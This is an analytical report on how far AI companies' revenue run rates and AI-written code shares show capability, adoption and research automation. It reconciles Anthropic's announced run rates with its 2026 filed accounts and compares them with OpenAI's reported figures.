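# How reliable are company revenue and AI-written code shares as indicators of AI progress?

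## What the two indicators are and what they are used to show

AI companies publish two figures that investors, forecasters and journalists read as signs of AI progress. One is revenue, usually stated as a run rate, which scales up the revenue of a recent short period, often a month, to a full year. The other is the AI-written code share, the fraction of a company's own code that it credits to AI. How much a reader can learn about AI progress from either figure depends on what they mean by progress and how many steps lie between it and the published number.

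Current headline figures for both indicators come from Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the Claude models. Its revenue run rate reached $81 billion on October 31, 2026, according to a stock-market filing cited in The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share*. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. Merged code is code that a team has accepted into its shared codebase, so the figure excludes drafts, suggestions and throwaway scripts.

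### Three claims

People use these figures to support three claims. The capability claim is that models can do things that earlier models could not. The adoption claim is that more people and firms use AI, and for more of their work. The research automation claim is that AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors, so advances in AI may start to speed up further advances.

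Commentators use these indicators when discussing several kinds of AI progress. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) takes continued fast growth in revenue as evidence that AI has become substantially more useful within months. The article, written for Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI trends, also cites a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that ties AI revenue to the automation of coding and AI research. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd also looks to the leading companies' revenue for signs of a change of pace. Anthropic prominently features the share of its code written by AI in an essay about recursive self-improvement, the prospect of an AI system designing and developing its own successor.

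Yet any of the three claims can be true while another is false. You and Bye expect that if model progress stopped tomorrow, revenue would almost certainly keep growing for a while as firms adopted existing models. That would be adoption without any new capability. Something close to the reverse happened at Anthropic in 2026, when there was new capability that customers could not yet pay for. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in November that the company's models were improving roughly twice as fast as a year earlier. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* adds that the models behind the acceleration were internal ones that Anthropic had not released.

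### From capability to a revenue figure

Improvements in a model's capabilities can raise a company's reported revenue through several steps. The model gets better at something that matters for a job customers want done, customers use it more and pay for that use, and the company calculates a revenue figure from their payments. Other factors also affect each step.

How useful a model is depends on the product built around it as well as on its capability. You and Bye describe GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, as a niche product that earned at most tens of millions of dollars a year. Use and revenue grew very quickly after OpenAI released ChatGPT and, a few months later, the stronger model GPT-4. Because a chat window that anyone could use and a better model arrived almost together, we can't tell from total revenue alone how much each contributed.

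How much customers use a model depends on competing models, trust, habit and the time of year, as well as on how useful the model is. Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a post by the blogger thezvi, attributes the slowdown to an impressive competing model from OpenAI, a cool reception for several Claude releases, and customers' problems with the data-retention terms of another. It also repeats claims that use dips in the summer. This is one commentator's untested explanation, but none of these causes requires Claude to have become less capable, and the slow quarter fell in the same year that METR found capability growing faster than before.

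Anthropic mostly charges customers by how much they use, an arrangement it calls "pay-for-intelligence" in its prospectus, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. But revenue also depends on price. If use doubles while the price per unit halves, revenue stays the same. Companies also bill by the token, a small chunk of text, so a model that uses twice as many tokens on the same job brings in twice the revenue without doing more work. Todd accepts that price can diverge from value but thinks it is more likely to fall below it, because competition from open-source models holds prices down. If he is right, revenue understates how useful the models are.

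Finally, reported revenue depends on accounting methods. When a customer buys access through a cloud platform, OpenAI records only its share of the payment as revenue, while Anthropic records the full payment, as You and Bye note. Identical sales therefore produce different revenue at the two companies.

Unlike most indicators, revenue can contribute to the progress it is used to measure. It pays for computing power, which is used to train better models, which earn more revenue. Todd describes this loop, as do You and Bye. A jump in revenue may therefore come before a gain in capability as well as after one, so anyone predicting next year's models has a reason to watch revenue even if it is a poor gauge of this year's.

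### From capability to research progress

The code share is part of a chain entirely within the company that runs from AI capability to code written, code merged, work done and finally research progress.

A more capable model writes more of a company's code only if staff use it to write code. At Anthropic, the AI-written share of code was in the low single digits of percent before February 2025, when the company launched a research preview of Claude Code. This tool lets the model edit files and run programs instead of offering text for an engineer to paste. Better models, a better tool and new working habits have all raised the share since then, and the percentage does not measure how much each contributed.

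How much of the written code a team merges depends on review. Review has also changed at Anthropic, where an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they can merge. If a company tightens or loosens its standard for accepting code, the merged share can shift even if the model's ability to write code stays the same.

Merged code is also an imperfect measure of finished work. Anthropic itself cautions that line counts capture quantity more than quality, and it reports that its staff now use Claude for work that would otherwise not have been done, such as exploratory tools and long-postponed cleanup. Some of this work is valuable, but much of it was presumably not considered worth a week of an engineer's time. The share of code written by AI also doesn't show whether total output has grown. A team can reach a high share by having AI write code that its engineers used to type,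 with no increase in the total, or by adding a lot of AI code to what people already wrote.

Research also involves work other than writing code. Someone has to decide which experiment is worth running, wait for the chips to run it and judge what the result means. Anthropic reports that its model Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in its ability to choose goals.

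Three terms distinguish the later links in this chain. *Coding uplift* is the factor by which AI speeds up the coding part of the work, so with a coding uplift of 2x, the same coding takes half the time. *Researcher uplift* is the factor by which AI raises a researcher's output across all their work, including reading, planning, debugging and meetings. *R&D acceleration* is the factor by which AI speeds up the laboratory's overall progress, which depends on computing power as well as labor.

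Researcher uplift can be much smaller than coding uplift. If a researcher spends 20 hours of a 40-hour week on coding, a coding uplift of 2x cuts those 20 hours to 10, and the week's work takes 30 hours. Her researcher uplift is 40/30, or about 1.33x. Even if AI cut the coding time to zero, the rest of her work would still take 20 hours, so her uplift would stop at 2x. These figures depend on her keeping the same mix of tasks and on AI not helping with the other half of her week. Thomas Kwa, who has modeled what Anthropic's code output implies for researcher uplift, warns that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. If her experiments already have to wait for chips, the laboratory as a whole may gain less than she does.

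Anthropic is an example of this gap. Staff who used its most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, as The Indian Express reports, while METR estimated the pace of the company's progress at about 2x. The 12x figure deserves little weight. METR considered the informal polls behind it very weak evidence, partly because people answered with little effort, and added that individual gains do not amount to a company-wide acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already objected to a staff survey because of its sample size, its framing and the known difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions. Even an accurate 12x figure would measure researcher uplift, not the R&D acceleration that METR estimated at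 2x.

Companies have begun to attach consequences to the last of these terms. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. It requires that the company observe or expect capability progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and that the speed-up plausibly come from AI automating the research rather than from faster growth in computing power or other inputs. The definition does not mention lines of code or require AI to do research without people. METR found that AI was speeding up Anthropic's work mostly as an assistant to human researchers.

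### Why not just use benchmarks?

Benchmarks measure capability more directly than either commercial figure does. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. In SWE-bench, for instance, a model receives a real codebase and bug report, and must write a change that fixes the bug and passes the project's own tests.

Any one benchmark covers a narrow range of skill and difficulty, so researchers combine them. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, gives each model a single score based on many benchmarks. Roughly, Epoch assumes that each benchmark has a difficulty and each model has an ability, then finds the values that best fit the recorded results. This makes it possible to compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark. The points have no natural unit, so a score of 150 is not "twice" a score of 75, and the useful measure is how many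 points the best models gain in a year. METR's figure for Anthropic uses Anthropic's own version of this index.

A time horizon is expressed in a familiar unit, the time a task takes a skilled person. METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, gives a model the same tasks, and estimates the task length at which the model succeeds at a given rate, usually 50%. The model may need much less time than the person. The horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. When METR first measured Claude Opus 4.5, its horizon was about 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The 80% figure is more relevant to anyone who wants to rely on the model's work without checking it.

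Benchmarks and time horizons become less useful as models improve. A benchmark saturates when models score close to 100%, after which it cannot measure further improvement. According to Anthropic, models went from low single digits to saturation on SWE-bench in two years, and from about 20% to saturation in fifteen months on CORE-Bench, which tests whether models can reproduce published research. Time horizons have no maximum score, but measuring them requires sufficiently long tasks, and Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, already reached the upper end of what METR could measure with its tasks. Benchmarks also favor work that is easy to check, and Infobae reports METR's warning that its index might therefore exaggerate the real improvement.

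Revenue has no such ceiling, and it comes from people who spend their own money and don't care about a model's test scores if it fails at their work. You and Bye call revenue a "real-world handle" on usefulness. Daily use by a company's own engineers offers a similar check, because they have to work with the code afterward, but a weaker one, because they work for the firm that sells the model. The code share also has a ceiling. A company at 80% can add at most 20 percentage points, however good its next model is.

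Company figures are also useful for tracking research automation because public benchmarks, as Anthropic points out, cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development. Most of the research happens inside the leading laboratories, so outsiders struggle to judge its pace, as Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Inviting an evaluator in only partly solves this problem. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Run rates and code shares are cruder evidence, but they are available to everyone.

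### Three tests of an indicator

How much either figure is worth comes down to three tests:

1. The company counts it the same way over time.
2. It moves when the thing of interest moves.
3. It does not move otherwise.

A thermometer fails the first test if somebody recalibrates it each month, the second if it is stuck at 40 degrees, and the third if its reading rises whenever sunlight hits it.

These tests apply separately to each claim an indicator is used to support. Suppose that ten thousand firms sign up this year for a model that came out last year, and revenue rises. The rise is good evidence of adoption, but revenue fails the third test as an indicator of capability, because it rose without a gain in capability. It fails the second test if the company develops a much stronger model but keeps it for its own researchers, because capability then increases while revenue stays flat for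 the time being.

An analyst can roughly allow for failures of the second and third tests if they know about the price cut, delayed release or wave of new customers involved. An undisclosed change in the counting is harder to deal with, because it produces a rise or fall that looks just like a real one, and a reader with only the published figures can't correct for it.

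## How AI company revenue is counted, and how reported figures compare with the accounts

Outsiders can now check how Anthropic counts its revenue. In October and November 2026, the company published its accounts in order to list on the stock market, and they cover months for which it had already announced run rates. OpenAI has published no such accounts. That autumn, the press reported OpenAI's run rate as nearly $70 billion and then, less than two weeks later, as almost $50 billion.

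### How companies calculate a run rate

The simplest run rate is one month's revenue multiplied by 12, which Mint describes as common practice among fast-growing Silicon Valley startups. One flaw is that months differ in length. A company that earns $10 million every day has a run rate of $3.36 billion based on February and $3.72 billion based on March, an 11% rise with no growth in daily revenue.

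OpenAI and Anthropic avoid this by starting from four weeks. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO* gave their formulas in March 2026, following a report by The Information, a technology news site. Both companies multiply four weeks of revenue by 13, which covers 364 days, and Anthropic adds its monthly subscriptions times 12. That wording leaves open whether Anthropic counts subscriptions twice. It does not, because the definition in its prospectus, the document a company publishes before selling shares to the public, limits the first part to consumption fees, the charges for use. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* gives the definition, which amounts to this:

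Run rate = 13 × (consumption fees of the past 28 days) + 12 × (monthly subscription fees)

The software developer and blogger Willison (2026) quotes the same two-part formula from a May 2026 Reuters Breakingviews column. Anthropic therefore seems to have used one formula from March to November, which would meet the first test of an indicator. None of the three descriptions covers the run rates Anthropic announced in 2025.

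A single one-time purchase can greatly inflate the run rate. Suppose a company collects $100 million in consumption fees over 28 days and $20 million a month in subscriptions. Its run rate is 13 × $100 million plus 12 × $20 million, or $1.54 billion. If one customer spends an extra $50 million in those four weeks on a one-time job, having a model rewrite its old software, the run rate jumps to $2.19 billion because the formula multiplies that $50 million by 13. If business then returns to normal, the company will take in about $1.59 billion over the year, so the run rate was 38% too high.

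Subscriptions dampen such swings, since most people who subscribe this month will also subscribe next month. But consumption brought in 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the investor-research firm Sacra. Most of the company's run rate therefore depends on how much customers used in the last four weeks.

### A $100 sale through a cloud provider

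The formula's result also depends on what a company counts as revenue. Many businesses buy AI models through an account they already hold with Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The cloud provider bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes the rest to the AI company.

When a customer spends $100 through a cloud provider, Anthropic books the whole $100 as revenue and treats the provider's fee as a cost (gross reporting). On sales through Microsoft's Azure cloud, OpenAI books only its own 20% share, or $20 (net reporting).

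Under US accounting rules, a company that controls the service before the customer receives it is the principal and books the full price, while a company that arranges the sale for someone else is an agent and books only its commission. According to The Decoder, Anthropic considers itself the primary provider of Claude wherever customers buy it, while OpenAI regards Microsoft as the primary provider on Azure. These positions need not conflict, because the companies have different contracts with their partners.

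Under a second, separate arrangement, OpenAI pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue, and it reports its revenue before subtracting that payment. A $100 direct sale therefore counts as $100, even though $20 goes to Microsoft. If the same customer moves to Azure and uses the models exactly as before, OpenAI's reported revenue from that customer drops from $100 to $20.

In *Anthropic is gaining on OpenAI's revenue, but hasn't yet eclipsed it*, Albergotti (2026) reported in April that OpenAI would add up to $8 billion to its run rate if it reported gross, citing a person familiar with the numbers. If all those sales were on the 20% terms, an $8 billion increase would mean that customers were spending $10 billion a year on OpenAI's models through cloud partners and OpenAI was counting $2 billion of it. OpenAI's run rate was about $25 billion in March, and Anthropic announced one of more than $30 billion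 on April 6. Adding $8 billion brings OpenAI to $33 billion, slightly ahead of Anthropic rather than behind, as Albergotti also concluded.

The comparison can also be made by estimating what Anthropic would report on a net basis. Cloud partners brought in 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, or about $7.8 billion, and the fees it paid to its sales partners were $2.7 billion higher than a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. Subtracting that $2.7 billion would lower its half-year revenue by one sixth, from $16.3 billion to about $13.6 billion. This is a rough estimate, since it leaves out the fees Anthropic was already paying the year before and treats all the partners as cloud providers. It suggests Anthropic keeps around $65 of a $100 cloud sale, far more than OpenAI's $20, so no single percentage will convert one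 company's figures into the other's.

Gross reporting also makes Anthropic's sales look more profitable at first glance, because the company records its partners' fees under sales and marketing rather than as a cost of serving customers. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Tom's Hardware calculates that Anthropic kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after serving costs in the first half of 2026, but only 66 cents after also subtracting partner fees and marketing.

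The choice between gross and net reporting matters much less for measuring a single company's growth. The share of Anthropic's revenue that came through cloud partners rose from 11% in 2023 to 48%. If the partners' fee was about a third throughout, gross reporting has exaggerated the company's growth by about 15%, over a period when its revenue grew several hundredfold. The choice causes serious problems when someone compares two companies that report differently, or when a series of figures over time mixes gross and net.

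### OpenAI's $70 billion and $50 billion

In mid-August 2026, press reports put OpenAI's run rate at over $40 billion. In late September, several outlets reported nearly $70 billion. Then on October 8 the Financial Times, citing financial documents that investors had received, put OpenAI's annualized revenue for September at almost $50 billion. According to Mint, the Financial Times attributed the figure of nearly $70 billion mainly to an attempt to make OpenAI directly comparable with Anthropic, whose run rate includes sales through cloud partners.

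The $70 billion figure may have been right as an estimate of OpenAI's revenue under Anthropic's counting method, but it was badly misleading as the next point in OpenAI's own series. Compared with the August figure, it would have meant growth of about 75% in seven weeks, while the $50 billion figure meant growth of about 25%.

The discarded number is better, however, for a comparison with Anthropic, whose run rate was $71 billion on September 30, based on the filing figures in The Business Times. The two companies' run rates were almost equal at the end of September by Anthropic's method, but Anthropic's was more than 40% higher when each company used its own method.

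The size of the correction is harder to accept without question, because it implies that the gap between gross and net revenue grew from at most $8 billion in April to $20 billion in September. On the 20% terms, customers would have been spending $25 billion a year through cloud partners, two and a half times as much as in April, while OpenAI's own run rate doubled. Such growth is possible in a year like 2026, but the explanation accounts only for most of the discrepancy, and outsiders cannot tell what made up the rest.

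OpenAI's reported second-quarter revenue of $6.7 billion is a partial check on its run-rate figures. It is equivalent to $26.8 billion a year, close to the $25 billion run rate of March and far below the $40 billion of August. If all three figures are right and count sales the same way, OpenAI's sales must have been fairly flat in the spring and then risen by about half between mid-May and August. Mint reports that sales sped up as businesses adopted OpenAI's newer models and coding tools, so the figures could be consistent. The August figure may also have already counted some sales more generously.

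Anthropic's quarterly revenue passed OpenAI's for the first time in the second quarter, when it reached about $11.6 billion. Anthropic would probably still lead if both companies used the same accounting. Adding a quarter of Albergotti's $8 billion brings OpenAI's revenue to $8.7 billion, still below Anthropic's. The two would be equal only if the gap between gross and net revenue had already been as large in the spring as it was in September.

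### What Anthropic's accounts show

Anthropic (2026) announced on October 26 that it had filed a registration statement, the legal document that contains the prospectus, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator. The accounts in that first version ended on June 30. An amendment on November 2 added the third quarter (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* gives the annual figures, and Sacra breaks them down by quarter.

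| Period | Anthropic's recognized revenue |
|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million |
| 2024 | $386 million |
| 2025 | $4,585 million |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4,731 million |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11,555 million |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $16,956 million |

The company took in more in one quarter of 2026 than in all of 2025. The first two quarters of 2026 add up to $16,286 million, which matches the half-year total in the original filing. Rijo notes that the third-quarter accounts are unaudited, so they carry somewhat less assurance than the annual figures.

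The lack of third-quarter accounts raised some suspicion in October, because Bloomberg had already reported revenue of $16.8 billion for the quarter, a marked slowdown. thezvi thought it unrealistic to expect accounts of that standard 26 days after the quarter ended. National Law Review points out that the June accounts would have become too old to use on November 13, so Anthropic would have had to add the September ones to list after that date. The revenue figure in the amendment was slightly higher than Bloomberg's.

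Anthropic's November 2 amendment left the run rate for October 31 blank, and National Law Review warned that the figure would confuse investors once it was added. The accounts stop at the end of September, while the run rate is for October and is calculated differently. The company later filled in $81 billion. Its third-quarter revenue multiplied by four is $68 billion, and its revenue over the twelve months to September 30 was $35 billion. All three figures fairly describe the same business, and the largest is more than twice the smallest because the company was growing so fast.

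Whether a company's value is compared with its run rate or its past year's revenue affects how expensive the shares look. The listing valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, including stock options and similar rights, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion*. That is 18.5 times the October run rate but more than 42 times the past year's revenue, so a fast-growing company that wants to raise money has a reason to cite its run rate.

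### Checking the run rates against the accounts

If Anthropic had inflated its run rates, they would imply more revenue than it later booked. This can be checked for the first quarter of 2026. Willison (2026) lists the run rates the company announced: about $9 billion at the end of 2025, $14 billion on February 12 and more than $30 billion on April 6.

These run rates can be turned into a quarter's revenue by assuming that the run rate grew by a constant percentage each day between statements. If it rises from A to B over T days, the daily growth rate g is ln(B/A)/T, and the revenue earned over those days is (B − A)/(365 × g).

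1. From December 31 to February 12 is 43 days. Growth from $9 billion to $14 billion is 1.03% a day, which gives revenue of $1.33 billion.
2. From February 12 to April 6 is 53 days. Growth from $14 billion to $30 billion is 1.44% a day. The quarter ends on the 47th of those days, with the run rate at $27.5 billion, and revenue up to then is $2.58 billion.

Together they make $3.9 billion. Anthropic booked $4.7 billion, 21% more, so the run rates understated its revenue.

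Most of the gap probably comes from how the run rates are dated. The formula covers the previous 28 days, so a run rate stated for April 6 reflects business around March 23, the middle of that period. Two weeks make a large difference when a company is growing by more than 1% a day. Dating every run rate 14 days earlier gives a first-quarter total of $4.7 billion, within 1% of the accounts.

The match is this close partly by luck. The two-week shift suits consumption fees better than subscriptions, and shifting the dates by 11 days instead, in proportion to consumption's share of revenue, gives $4.5 billion. The estimate also depends on the exact figure behind "more than $30 billion", which might be $30.1 billion or $32 billion. The assumption of steady growth matters less. On the original dates, joining the stated run rates with straight lines gives $4.1 billion, compared with $3.9 billion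 under steady growth.

Later figures allow the same calculation for the next two quarters. Anthropic said on May 28 that its run rate had passed $47 billion earlier that month, and Reuters' sources said it passed $65 billion in July. The calculation assumes these happened on May 14 and July 31. The filing gives run rates of $71 billion for September 30 and $81 billion for October 31.

| Quarter of 2026 | Run rates added up, dates as stated | Run rates added up, dates 14 days earlier | Recognized revenue |
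|---|---|---|---|
| First | $3.9 billion | $4.7 billion | $4.7 billion |
| Second | $11.1 billion | $12.2 billion | $11.6 billion |
| Third | $16.5 billion | $17.1 billion | $17.0 billion |

In the second and third quarters, the accounts fall between the two estimates, which are closer together because growth had slowed, so two weeks made less difference. A rougher check on the second half of 2025 gives a similar result. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* puts the run rate at $4 billion in July 2025. Connecting that figure, placed in mid-July, to the $9 billion at the end of the year gives revenue of $3.0 billion to $3.2 billion for the half-year, while Anthropic booked $3.4 billion.

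Anthropic's run rates were therefore reliable in the sense that matters most here, because over five quarters they never far exceeded the revenue the company booked. A sustained exaggeration of 25% or more would have been obvious. Anyone following the run rates through 2026 would have had a good picture of Anthropic's revenue months before the accounts appeared.

The check is too coarse to confirm any single announcement. If the February figure had been 10% too high because of one customer's unusual month, correcting it would change the first-quarter sum by only about 5%, much less than the uncertainty over dates. The check also can't assess the choice between gross and net reporting, because Anthropic includes cloud sales at full price in both the run rate and the accounts. It tests only whether the company counted its sales correctly, not why customers bought more.

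The run rates also give some information that quarterly accounts lack. Anthropic's run rate rose by only about 9% from the end of July to the end of September, then by 14% in October alone. The third-quarter accounts combine the slow growth of August and September with faster growth in July, and they end before growth picked up again in October.

### Leaks, announcements and prospectuses

Revenue figures for AI companies reach the public in several ways, and the people who supply them have different motives and face different penalties for errors.

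A leak usually comes from an unnamed person who may hold shares, want to buy some, or work for a competitor. Readers can't judge that person's motive, and nobody has to correct the figure afterward. Albergotti, who has covered the technology industry for years, warns that leaked numbers hardly ever match those that companies publish when they go public. The leaks about Anthropic were more accurate. Bloomberg's figure for the third quarter was within 1% of the filing, and the run-rate formula that The Information reported in March was essentially the one in the prospectus. But the leaked $70 billion for OpenAI was 40% above the figure in the documents that investors had seen. One likely reason for the difference is that accounting rules define quarterly revenue, so it's clear what a leaked figure measures, while a run rate can be reported without its definition.

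Figures in a funding announcement come from the company itself. US law prohibits fraud in the sale of shares even when the company is private, and investors who put in billions of dollars will normally have seen its accounts. But to win damages for fraud, they generally have to show that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly. The company can also legally choose which figure to announce and when. Anthropic tended to announce run rates when it passed a round number or closed a funding round. A company can say nothing after a bad month, so a series of accurate announcements can make its revenue growth look smoother than it was.

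A prospectus exposes the company to much more legal risk. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy the shares can sue over a material misstatement in the registration statement without proving that anyone intended it. Directors and the banks that sell the shares are liable too, unless they can show that they investigated properly. They therefore have a reason to check both the accounts and the run rate in the prospectus, which auditors do not sign off on. SEC staff also question companies about their accounting policies and claims before a listing. Their review is not a guarantee, and the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard warning that the SEC has neither approved nor disapproved the shares. The October version is also marked as incomplete and subject to change.

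Companies still want to look attractive in a prospectus. Anthropic chose to include a run rate from a month after the period its accounts covered, by which time the figure had risen $10 billion from its level at the end of September. But it had to define the run rate and print it in the same document as the slower third quarter.

Anthropic sold shares to the public on November 18 and must now publish accounts every quarter, so readers will be able to check its future run rates against them within months. OpenAI has filed confidentially to go public and may list as early as 2027. Until it publishes that filing, readers have no public definition of its run rate and no accounts to compare it with, so its $50 billion figure deserves less confidence than Anthropic's $81 billion.

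## What revenue growth shows about capability and adoption

Anthropic's accounts support its announced run rates but don't show why customers paid so much more in 2026 than in 2025. A company's revenue grows when it wins more customers, when each customer uses its models more, or when it charges more per unit of use. A better model is one of many possible causes of each of these changes.

### Customers, use and price

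For a company that charges by the token:

Revenue = customers × tokens per customer × price per token

The growth factors multiply in the same way. If a company doubles its customers, each customer uses 7.5 times as many tokens, and the price per token falls to a fifth, revenue grows by 2 × 7.5 × 1/5, or threefold. An outsider who knows only that revenue tripled and the price fell to a fifth can work out that total token use grew by 3 × 5, or fifteenfold, but can't tell how much of that growth came from added customers and how much from greater use per customer.

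The corporate-card company Ramp publishes enough data to roughly separate changes in price, customer numbers and use per customer for a real month. Its lead economist, Kharazian (2026), reports in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that AI spending by businesses on Ramp rose 1.65% in October 2026, while the average price per million tokens fell 21% in a month. Token use therefore grew about 29% (1.0165/0.79 ≈ 1.29). The share of businesses paying for AI rose from 55.9% to 56.8%, which is 1.6% more customers, so tokens per customer grew about 27%. These estimates are rough because some of the businesses pay only for subscriptions, but token use grew much faster than spending.

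An average price can fall without any company cutting its prices. *AI's $1 Trillion Bet*, in Outlook Business, cites an August report by the investment firm 360 ONE Asset, which found that the average price per token had dropped about 45% since May, partly because users were moving to cheaper open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Some prices at the top of the market had risen in the spring. The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* reports that OpenAI raised its prices by up to 92% with GPT-5.5 and that Anthropic's Opus 4.7 cost significantly more than the model before it.

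Token use can grow faster than the amount of work done, especially with agents, which are models that carry out a task in many steps and often call tools or run code. If the tokens needed per task rose fivefold in the example above, fifteenfold growth in tokens would mean only threefold growth in tasks.

### Growth without better models

Revenue can keep growing for a while as firms adopt existing models, and sales efforts speed this up. Anthropic states in its prospectus that selling through Amazon, Google and Microsoft gives it access to their vast sales networks and existing customers (Reuters, *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners*, 2026).

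How much a customer uses AI depends partly on how much money it has. The median venture-backed startup spent $76 per employee per month on AI, compared with $7 at firms owned by private equity, according to Ramp data in Freedom Bunker's *1% Of Companies Account For 80% Of OpenAI And Anthropic Spending* (2026). Some venture investors hold shares in both Anthropic and its customers. If these investors stopped funding startups, AI revenue would probably fall even if the models didn't change.

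Revenue growth also depends on computing supply, since a company can't sell tokens without the chips to produce them. Anthropic secured $5 billion of computing capacity through short-term commitments in the third quarter of 2026, at a much higher cost than under multiyear contracts, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*. When supply is the limit, a new data center can raise revenue as much as a new model can. Asianet Newsable also mentions demand from developers who buy a model's outputs to train their own systems (distillation). Anthropic has tried to limit this practice but has not disclosed how much revenue comes from it.

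Price cuts always lower revenue per token, but they may raise total revenue if customers respond strongly enough. After a 21% cut, customers have to use 27% more tokens to keep revenue level, and token use grew only slightly more than that in October, by 29%. In Freedom Bunker's *It's Very Clear In The Data* (2026), Ramp's co-CEO Eric Glyman says that cheaper AI raised total spending until the autumn of 2026 and then stopped doing so. He argues that models have become good enough for much of the work businesses buy them for. Accounting, for example, may need a certain level of intelligence and gain little from more. Glyman says this may be temporary, and he admits to making up the numbers in his illustration. But if he is right, revenue doesn't reflect capability gains beyond what customers' current tasks require, so it fails the second test of an indicator.

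Customers can also switch between rivals, which changes each company's revenue without necessarily changing the total. Among businesses on Ramp in October, 44.8% paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 56.8% paid for AI of any kind, so at least 28.6%, or about half of those buying AI, paid both companies. These businesses can move work from one to the other without signing up for anything new.

### The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic

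To cancel out this switching, You and Bye add the two companies' run rates together.

| Date | Combined run rate | Annual growth since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | $2.1 billion | – |
| Start of 2025 | $6.5 billion | 3.1x |
| Start of 2026 | $30 billion | 4.7x |
| August 2026 | $105 billion | 7.5x (annualized) |

Anthropic's run rate grew ninefold in 2025, from $1 billion to $9 billion, but the company started far behind OpenAI and may have taken some of OpenAI's business. The combined series mostly excludes such gains, because a dollar of revenue that moves from one company to the other doesn't change the sum. But the companies book cloud sales differently, so a customer who moves $100 of spending from OpenAI's models on Azure to Claude adds $80 to the total. The series also omits Google and the makers of open-weight models, although You and Bye believe that OpenAI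 and Anthropic make up most of the market for the most capable models.

You and Bye warn against taking the exact growth rates literally, since both the dates and the amounts are uncertain. In an older dataset, Epoch AI assumed that a press report of a company's revenue could be about 30% too high or too low, and its date about two weeks off. Anthropic's accounts have since ruled out sustained errors of that size in its 2026 figures. The evidence is weaker for OpenAI's $40 billion for August, which is more than a third of the combined total.

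The $40 billion figure was an estimate by investors, according to Hindustan Times' *Why is OpenAI's annualized revenue $20 billion below earlier estimates?*. When the investors learned that OpenAI's revenue had grown by about 70%, they added this growth to the $40 billion and got the nearly $70 billion that the press reported in September. The arithmetic supports this account over the explanation that they had converted OpenAI's revenue to Anthropic's accounting method. $40 billion times 1.7 is $68 billion, which matches the figure CNBC had reported, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations*. If the investors did make this mistake, the $70 billion was never an estimate of OpenAI's sales by Anthropic's method, and it can't show that the two companies had equal revenue in September.

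The August estimate itself is about right. Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026) reports that OpenAI said its run rate grew more than 70% in the third quarter. If the run rate ended September at $50 billion, it began July at about $29 billion. Steady growth would put it at $38 billion in mid-August and give revenue of $9.8 billion for the quarter. Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *AI to ROI News & Analysis*, put the quarter at $10 billion. The investors apparently erred by applying a whole quarter's growth to a mid-quarter figure. Replacing $40 billion with $38 billion would lower the combined total only from $105 billion to $103 billion.

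The combined run rate of Anthropic and OpenAI was about $121 billion at the end of September ($71 billion for Anthropic and about $50 billion for OpenAI). This was four times its level at the start of the year, but growth had slowed. The combined run rate doubled about every three and a half months in the first quarter and about every four months from April to early August. At the pace of August and September, doubling would take seven to ten months, depending on exactly when the combined run rate reached $105 billion.

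### One surge or several steps

In one of You and Bye's two readings, the growth in 2026 may have been a temporary surge that began when coding agents became good enough for everyday work, around the time Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. ChatGPT provides a precedent for such a surge. Epoch AI estimates in *OpenAI’s revenue has been growing 3x a year since 2024* (2025) that OpenAI's revenue grew at 13.8x a year from March to December 2023, then at 3.2x a year until August 2025. Epoch AI chose a curve with a single change in growth rate because it fitted the data much better than a curve with a constant growth rate.

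The other reading is that each major step in capability starts its own S-shaped adoption curve. Growth is slow at first, then fast, then levels off once most people who want the product have it. If a new curve starts whenever the last one flattens, total revenue can keep growing quickly for a long time. You and Bye suggest that the next steps could be agents that take on large projects, or broad automation of office work outside coding.

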